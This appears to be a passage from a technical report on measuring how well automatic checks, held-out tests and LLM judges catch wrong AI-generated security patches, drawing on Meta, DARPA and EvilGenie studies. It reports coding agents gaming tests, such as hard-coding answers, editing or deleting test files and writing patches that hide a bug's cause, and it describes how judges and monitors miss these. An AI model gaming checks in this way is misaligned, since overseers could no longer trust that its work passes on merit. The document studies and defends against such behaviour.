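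A reviewer can recover a correct fix that every automatic response would lose. For the 36 flagged patches in the example, spending 20 minutes on each would take 12 hours and recover six fixes, or two hours per fix. That is worthwhile if writing a fix from scratch takes a day, and probably not if it takes an hour. Each flag should include its evidence, such as the input that still crashes the program, or the failed test's output before and after the patch. The reviewer's decisions also show how often the check is wrong on new bugs, which have no reference fix.

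Google currently has people review patches that have already passed its automatic checks. OSS-Fuzz now attaches patches from CodeMender, a code-security agent from Google DeepMind, to eligible reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, describe what happens before a maintainer receives one:

1. Google checks the project's guidelines and withholds patches if the project restricts AI-written code.
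2. The pipeline tests the patch in an isolated environment, where it must compile, stop the crash and cause no failures in the functionality tests.
3. During the beta phase, Google engineers personally review the proposed patches.

Projects can opt out at any time. OSS-Fuzz reports the vulnerability whether or not it has a patch, so when a check wrongly rejects a patch, maintainers lose a ready-made fix but still learn about the bug.

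Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches the engineers reject or mention replaying hidden variants. They call the engineers' review temporary. The automatic checks they list would accept the length-byte patch that puts its guard only in `parse_title`.

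## Measuring what each check catches and what it wrongly rejects

Before a team stops reading every patch, as Google plans to, it needs to know how many wrong patches its automatic checks accept and how many correct ones they reject. It can measure both in four steps:

1. Collect patches that stop the reproducer, from the agents and projects that the loop will handle. Keep those that the loop's other checks reject.
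2. Have experts label each patch correct or wrong without seeing any check's verdict.
3. Run every check on every patch, including patches that another check has already rejected.
4. Use the recorded verdicts to calculate what each check does alone and after the others.

### What to calculate

Three measures describe the check in the earlier example, which rejected 36 of 100 patches:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
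|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct patches among those accepted | 54 of 64, or 84% |
| Share of wrong patches caught | Wrong patches rejected, out of all wrong patches | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| False-rejection rate | Correct patches rejected, out of all correct patches | 6 of 60, or 10% |

A fourth measure, the extra catch, applies to a check that runs after others. It is the share of wrong patches missed by the earlier checks that the new check rejects. This can differ greatly from the share the check catches when run alone. Suppose a second check, run alone, rejects 24 of the 40 wrong patches, as well as 3 correct patches that the first check accepts. After the first check, only 10 wrong patches remain for the second to find.

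| Wrong patches the second check finds among the 10 | Extra catch | Wrong patches left | Correct patches left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the first check caught all 24 already | 0% | 10 | 51 | 83.6% |
| 6, if the two checks' catches are unrelated | 60% | 4 | 51 | 92.7% |
| All 10 | 100% | 0 | 51 | 100% |

In the top row, the second check lowers precision slightly, from 84.4% to 83.6%, because it removes three correct patches and no wrong ones. False rejections also accumulate when checks run in sequence. If four checks each reject 5% of correct patches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject about 19% of correct patches.

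The order of the checks doesn't change which patches pass all of them, but it changes how much each check appears to contribute. In PatchBench, the variants rejected 33 of the Codex patches that stopped the reproducer, but the behaviour checks would have rejected up to 14 of those anyway. A team should report what each check catches alone and what it catches when it runs last. The second number is how many more patches would get through if the team removed the check.

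### Meta's 73 patches

The closest published example of this method is the study Meta released with AutoPatchBench in April 2025. Meta's patch generator, using Llama 4 Maverick, attempted the 113 simpler bugs in the benchmark and produced 73 patches that stopped the reproducer from crashing the program. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes. It compared the behaviour of the patches that survived with that of the maintainers' fixes, and security experts also judged all the surviving patches.

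| Stage | Patches left | Correct patches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the reproducer | 73 | 5 to 34 | 7% to 47% |
| Survived ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| Passed differential testing | 12 | 5 | 42% |

The top row has ranges because nobody labelled the 29 patches that fuzzing removed. If all 29 were wrong, fuzzing caught 43% of the wrong patches and rejected no correct ones. If five were correct, it rejected half of the correct patches. A fuzzer can reject a correct patch by finding an unrelated bug. Meta reduced this risk by keeping only bugs whose official fix had survived fuzzing, but a real project has no such filter.

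The 44 survivors are not the 44 patches that succeeded on the first attempt, and Meta doesn't say how far the two groups overlap.

Differential testing rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches (82%) and none of the 5 correct ones. Five is too few to conclude that the check rarely rejects correct patches. If it rejected 45% of them, all five would still pass about 5% of the time, so the data can't rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level.

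Meta reports that the test agreed with the experts on 84% of the patches. That rate is a poor measure of the test when nearly all patches are wrong, since a check that rejected all 44 would have agreed on 89%.

The seven wrong patches may have passed because of gaps in the method Meta describes. An agent may repair a different function from the one the maintainers repaired, so the tool first finds the call chains that lead to each patched function and the lowest function those chains share. It then uses a debugger to compare arguments, return values and local variables one level above that function. If one patch to the length-byte program changed `copy_field` and another changed `parse_title`, the tool would compare these values in the function that calls `parse_title`.

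Wrong patches can get through in several ways. If both programs time out, the tool treats them as equivalent. It ignores any field whose name contains "build" or "time", because build identifiers had caused false alarms. A patch that corrupted a video frame's `timestamp` could therefore pass. For some bugs, the reproducer never reached the comparison point in the officially fixed program, which left nothing to compare. Meta doesn't say which of these gaps, if any, let the seven through.

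Meta reported that 5–11% of the bugs ended with a patch that passed every check, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick produced such patches for 12 of 113 bugs, but by the experts' labels only 5 (4%) were repaired. The models are now old, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest.

Precision also depends on how many of the patches were correct before the check, so Meta's 42% would not hold for a better agent. On PatchBench, about 61% of the Codex patches that stopped the reproducer were correct. If a batch held 61 correct patches and 39 wrong ones, Meta's differential test would let 7 of the wrong ones through, for a precision of 90%.

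False rejections also do more harm when more of the patches are correct. If the test also rejected 10% of correct patches, it would have lost half a correct patch on average in Meta's batch while removing 32 wrong ones, but it would lose six correct patches in the better batch. A team that changes to a stronger model should measure its checks again, because a false-rejection rate that hardly mattered before may now mean losing many correct patches.

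### The patch audit in DARPA's competition paper

Zhang and colleagues audited patches that had passed automatic checks. They gave the competition's 63 planted vulnerabilities to two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval (a minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta). Both ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and received a working reproducer and the sanitizer report. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability and up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed each patch that built, stopped the reproducer from triggering the vulnerability and passed the functionality tests.

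| Agent | Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed the automatic checks | At least one patch correct | No patch correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

Zhang and colleagues present the 38% and 46% as shares of patches, but the totals match their counts of repaired vulnerabilities (33 + 20 = 53 and 31 + 26 = 57). The share of individual patches that were wrong could be higher or lower, because a vulnerability with one correct patch and two wrong ones counts as repaired, while one whose nine attempts yielded only one patch, a wrong one, counts as a failure.

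The experts reviewed only patches that had passed the automatic checks, so the audit gives precision but not the share of wrong patches the checks caught or the share of correct ones they rejected.

Shen and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code were wrong despite passing all automatic validation. Both numbers are in the paper, but they come from different evaluations. The 38% is Claude Code's result in the audit. The 16% comes from the competition's scoring, which counted 37 of Team Atlanta's patches and found 31 accurate (83.8%) and 6 wrong.

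The scoring left out duplicates, and under DARPA's rules a patch that failed the functionality tests did not count as inaccurate. Kim and colleagues report that 11 of Team Atlanta's 42 patches (26%) were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report the two measures separately, with 16–21% for the competition's top two teams and 38–46% for the two agents in the audit.

The audit is most useful for its descriptions of the faults that automatic checks missed. Some of the guardrails in earlier sections might have caught these faults, but nobody has run those guardrails on these patches.

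| Fault | Example | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch hides the cause | In Java libraries for PDF and Office files, a fixed limit on the number of iterations instead of a repair to an endless loop | A valid file that needs more iterations than the limit |
| The repair is incomplete | In systemd and libexif, a patch where a memory function is called instead of inside the function | A held-out variant that reaches the function from another caller |
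| Valid output changes | In libavif, wrong colours at the edges of an image | Comparing output with the old program on valid images |
| The patch adds a bug | In systemd, a removed call that frees memory, which causes a leak | A count of such calls, or leak detection |
| The agent misunderstands the format | In Wireshark, trusting the length that a packet states for itself | A held-out variant that states a false length |

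The libavif patch produced wrong colours. Converting an image's stored colours to red, green and blue uses neighbouring pixels, and the patch handled them wrongly at the border. A test that checked only the size of the decoded image would miss this fault.

It is unclear from the competition's results which checks made the better systems better, because each team combined its checks with different agents and strategies. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate teams replayed several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the patch. Shellphish's system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strict filtering and the particular bugs it patched explain much of that result. With only 11 patches to judge from, the system's true share of wrong patches could be as high as 24%.

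### A comparison of three detectors on contest problems

The most direct comparison of kinds of guardrail comes from contest programming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests, a language-model judge and detection of test-file edits with human review. The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, some test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

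Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Agents cheated much more on these. Codex hard-coded answers on 44% of them, compared with 0.7% of the other 145.

| Detector | What it flagged | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test-file edits | One edit and five deletions, all by Gemini | All six solutions were correct |
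| Held-out tests | 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one | 4 were honest attempts; 3 shortcuts on unambiguous problems passed every test |
| GPT-5 as judge, on solutions by Codex and Claude Code | Most of the 12 confirmed cases of cheating | Missed 2 and raised 3 false alarms among 308 solutions |

Gabor and colleagues concluded that the judge was highly effective and that held-out tests added little. The two checks could easily rank differently in a crash-repair loop.

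Gabor and colleagues were measuring whether an agent had cheated, while a repair loop has to check whether a patch is correct. Three of the four honest solutions that failed a hidden test were too slow, and the fourth missed an edge case. Gabor and colleagues count these as false alarms, but a repair loop should reject all four. Rejecting solutions for test-file edits, however, could lose correct work, because Gemini deleted the test script only after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up.

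Contest solutions are also easier to judge than security patches. The programs are short and the problem statement defines the right answer, whereas the right limit in a guard such as `n > 64` depends on the file format. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger projects, as the monitors in ImpossibleBench did. On the unambiguous problems, the judge's only false alarm was an honest solution with an adjustable parameter. Correct repairs to memory errors often add a numeric limit, which might look just as suspicious to a judge.

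Held-out variants may also do better or worse in crash repair than Gabor and colleagues' hidden tests did. The researchers drew those tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, whereas a repair team can choose variants close to the limit a patch should enforce.

The judge missed no cheating on the unambiguous problems, but the published percentages imply that the two agents hard-coded answers on only four of them. A judge that missed half of all cheating would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

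The human labels also depend partly on the detectors. Reviewers examined 27 cases, nearly all because a model or another detector had flagged them, and spot-checked only some of the rest. If every detector missed a cheat, the researchers probably counted that solution as honest. This makes all the detectors look better than they are, so experts should label patches without regard to the checks' verdicts.

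### The experiment that nobody has published

No published study appears to have switched edit limits or diff rules on and off in a crash-repair loop. Zhang and colleagues list this gap among their paper's limitations and explain that filling it would mean moving seven large systems onto one platform. Tan and colleagues switched diff rules on and off, but in tools that predate language-model agents. Le and colleagues instead varied the build instructions, the reproducer and the model, and Iranmanesh and colleagues ran P2Patch with and without its attacking agent. Zhong and colleagues varied access to the tests, but on coding tasks that could not be solved honestly.

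A team could measure what each check catches and what it wrongly rejects by running one agent in five experimental arms. In every arm, the loop replays the reproducer and runs the project's existing tests.

| Arm | Edit scope | Diff rules |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | Off |
| Second baseline | Off | Off |
| Edit scope only | On | Off |
| Diff rules only | Off | On |
| Both | On | On |

With the edit scope off, the loop evaluates the agent's own working directory, so a changed Makefile takes effect. The second baseline measures how much results vary between identical runs. Without it, if the agent repaired a bug in the baseline but not under the edit scope, a chance difference could be mistaken for harm done by the edit scope. The prompt should state the same file limits in every arm, since otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of the wording as well as the enforcement.

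The loop should also run every check on every submitted patch in every arm and record the verdicts, showing the agent only those from checks the arm enforces. The hidden verdicts in the baseline give each check's catch and false-rejection rates on a fixed set of patches. The other arms show what happens when the agent can react to the verdicts, since it may replace one wrong patch with another.

An open-source agent would be the better choice because the team can inspect how it works. Le and colleagues used the open-source agent OpenCode for their controlled experiments, and later found that undocumented behaviour in Claude Code was causing unintended timeouts. Such a timeout looks the same as a model failure in the results.

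The bugs used to test the checks should come from ARVO, without Meta's requirement that the official fix change a C or C++ file, because an edit scope does the most harm on the bugs this requirement excludes. These bugs may be rare, so the team should include more of them than a random sample would, then weight the results to reflect their true share.

Two experts should label each patch as correct, leaving the bug unfixed, breaking valid behaviour, or unclear, and a third should settle disagreements. They shouldn't know which experimental arm a patch came from, though a patch that edits the Makefile will reveal that the edit limit was off. They also need to label rejected patches, because calculating the false-rejection rate requires those labels.

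Labelling mistakes distort the measured false-rejection rate most when a check rarely rejects correct patches. Suppose a batch has 600 correct patches and 400 wrong ones, and the experts mistakenly label 20 of the wrong ones correct. A check that catches 75% of wrong patches and never rejects a correct one will reject about 15 of those 20. Its measured false-rejection rate will be about 15 out of the 620 patches labelled correct, or 2.4%, although the true rate is zero. The team should have the experts recheck every patch that they labelled correct and a check rejected.

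The number of patches needed in the sample depends on the question. The figures below assume 95% confidence and, for comparisons between two arms, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Question | Patches or runs needed |
|---|---|
| Is the false-rejection rate below 5%? | 59 correct patches, with none rejected |
| Is it below 1%? | 299 correct patches, with none rejected |
| What is a rate near 5%, to within 2 points? | About 460 correct patches |
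| Do agents ever attempt an edit that occurs in 1% of runs? | 299 runs |
| Does a check cut the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 40% to 30%? | About 360 accepted patches in each arm |
| From 40% to 35%? | About 1,470 accepted patches in each arm |

These numbers assume that each patch comes from a different bug. Patches for the same bug tend to look alike, so a rule that wrongly rejects one will often reject the others. At worst, 500 patches for 100 bugs provide no more information than 100 patches for 100 different bugs. Using the same bugs in all five arms makes the arms easier to compare, because a bug that is hard in one arm is usually hard in the rest.

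Testing five arms on 400 bugs would take 2,000 runs. Shen and colleagues spent about $6,500 running 11 agents on 213 tasks, or roughly $2.80 per run. At that rate, the model costs would be around $5,600. Labelling would cost far more, because having two experts read every patch would take about 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks, if each reading takes 20 minutes. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues' audit took one person-week per agent.

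Sampling would reduce the work. Suppose the checks flag 500 of the 2,000 patches. The experts could label all 500 and a random 300 of the other 1,500, which would cut the labelling to about 13 weeks. Each of those 300 would represent five unflagged patches, so if 30 of them are wrong, the estimate is about 150 wrong patches that no check flagged.

A team could first test its diff rules on the patches that 1Password classified and published, which requires no agent runs. But those patches cover only six vulnerabilities, so the results could differ greatly from those on a wider set of bugs. A rule could look far worse if it wrongly rejects the usual fix for one of the six, or far better if it happens to suit all of them.
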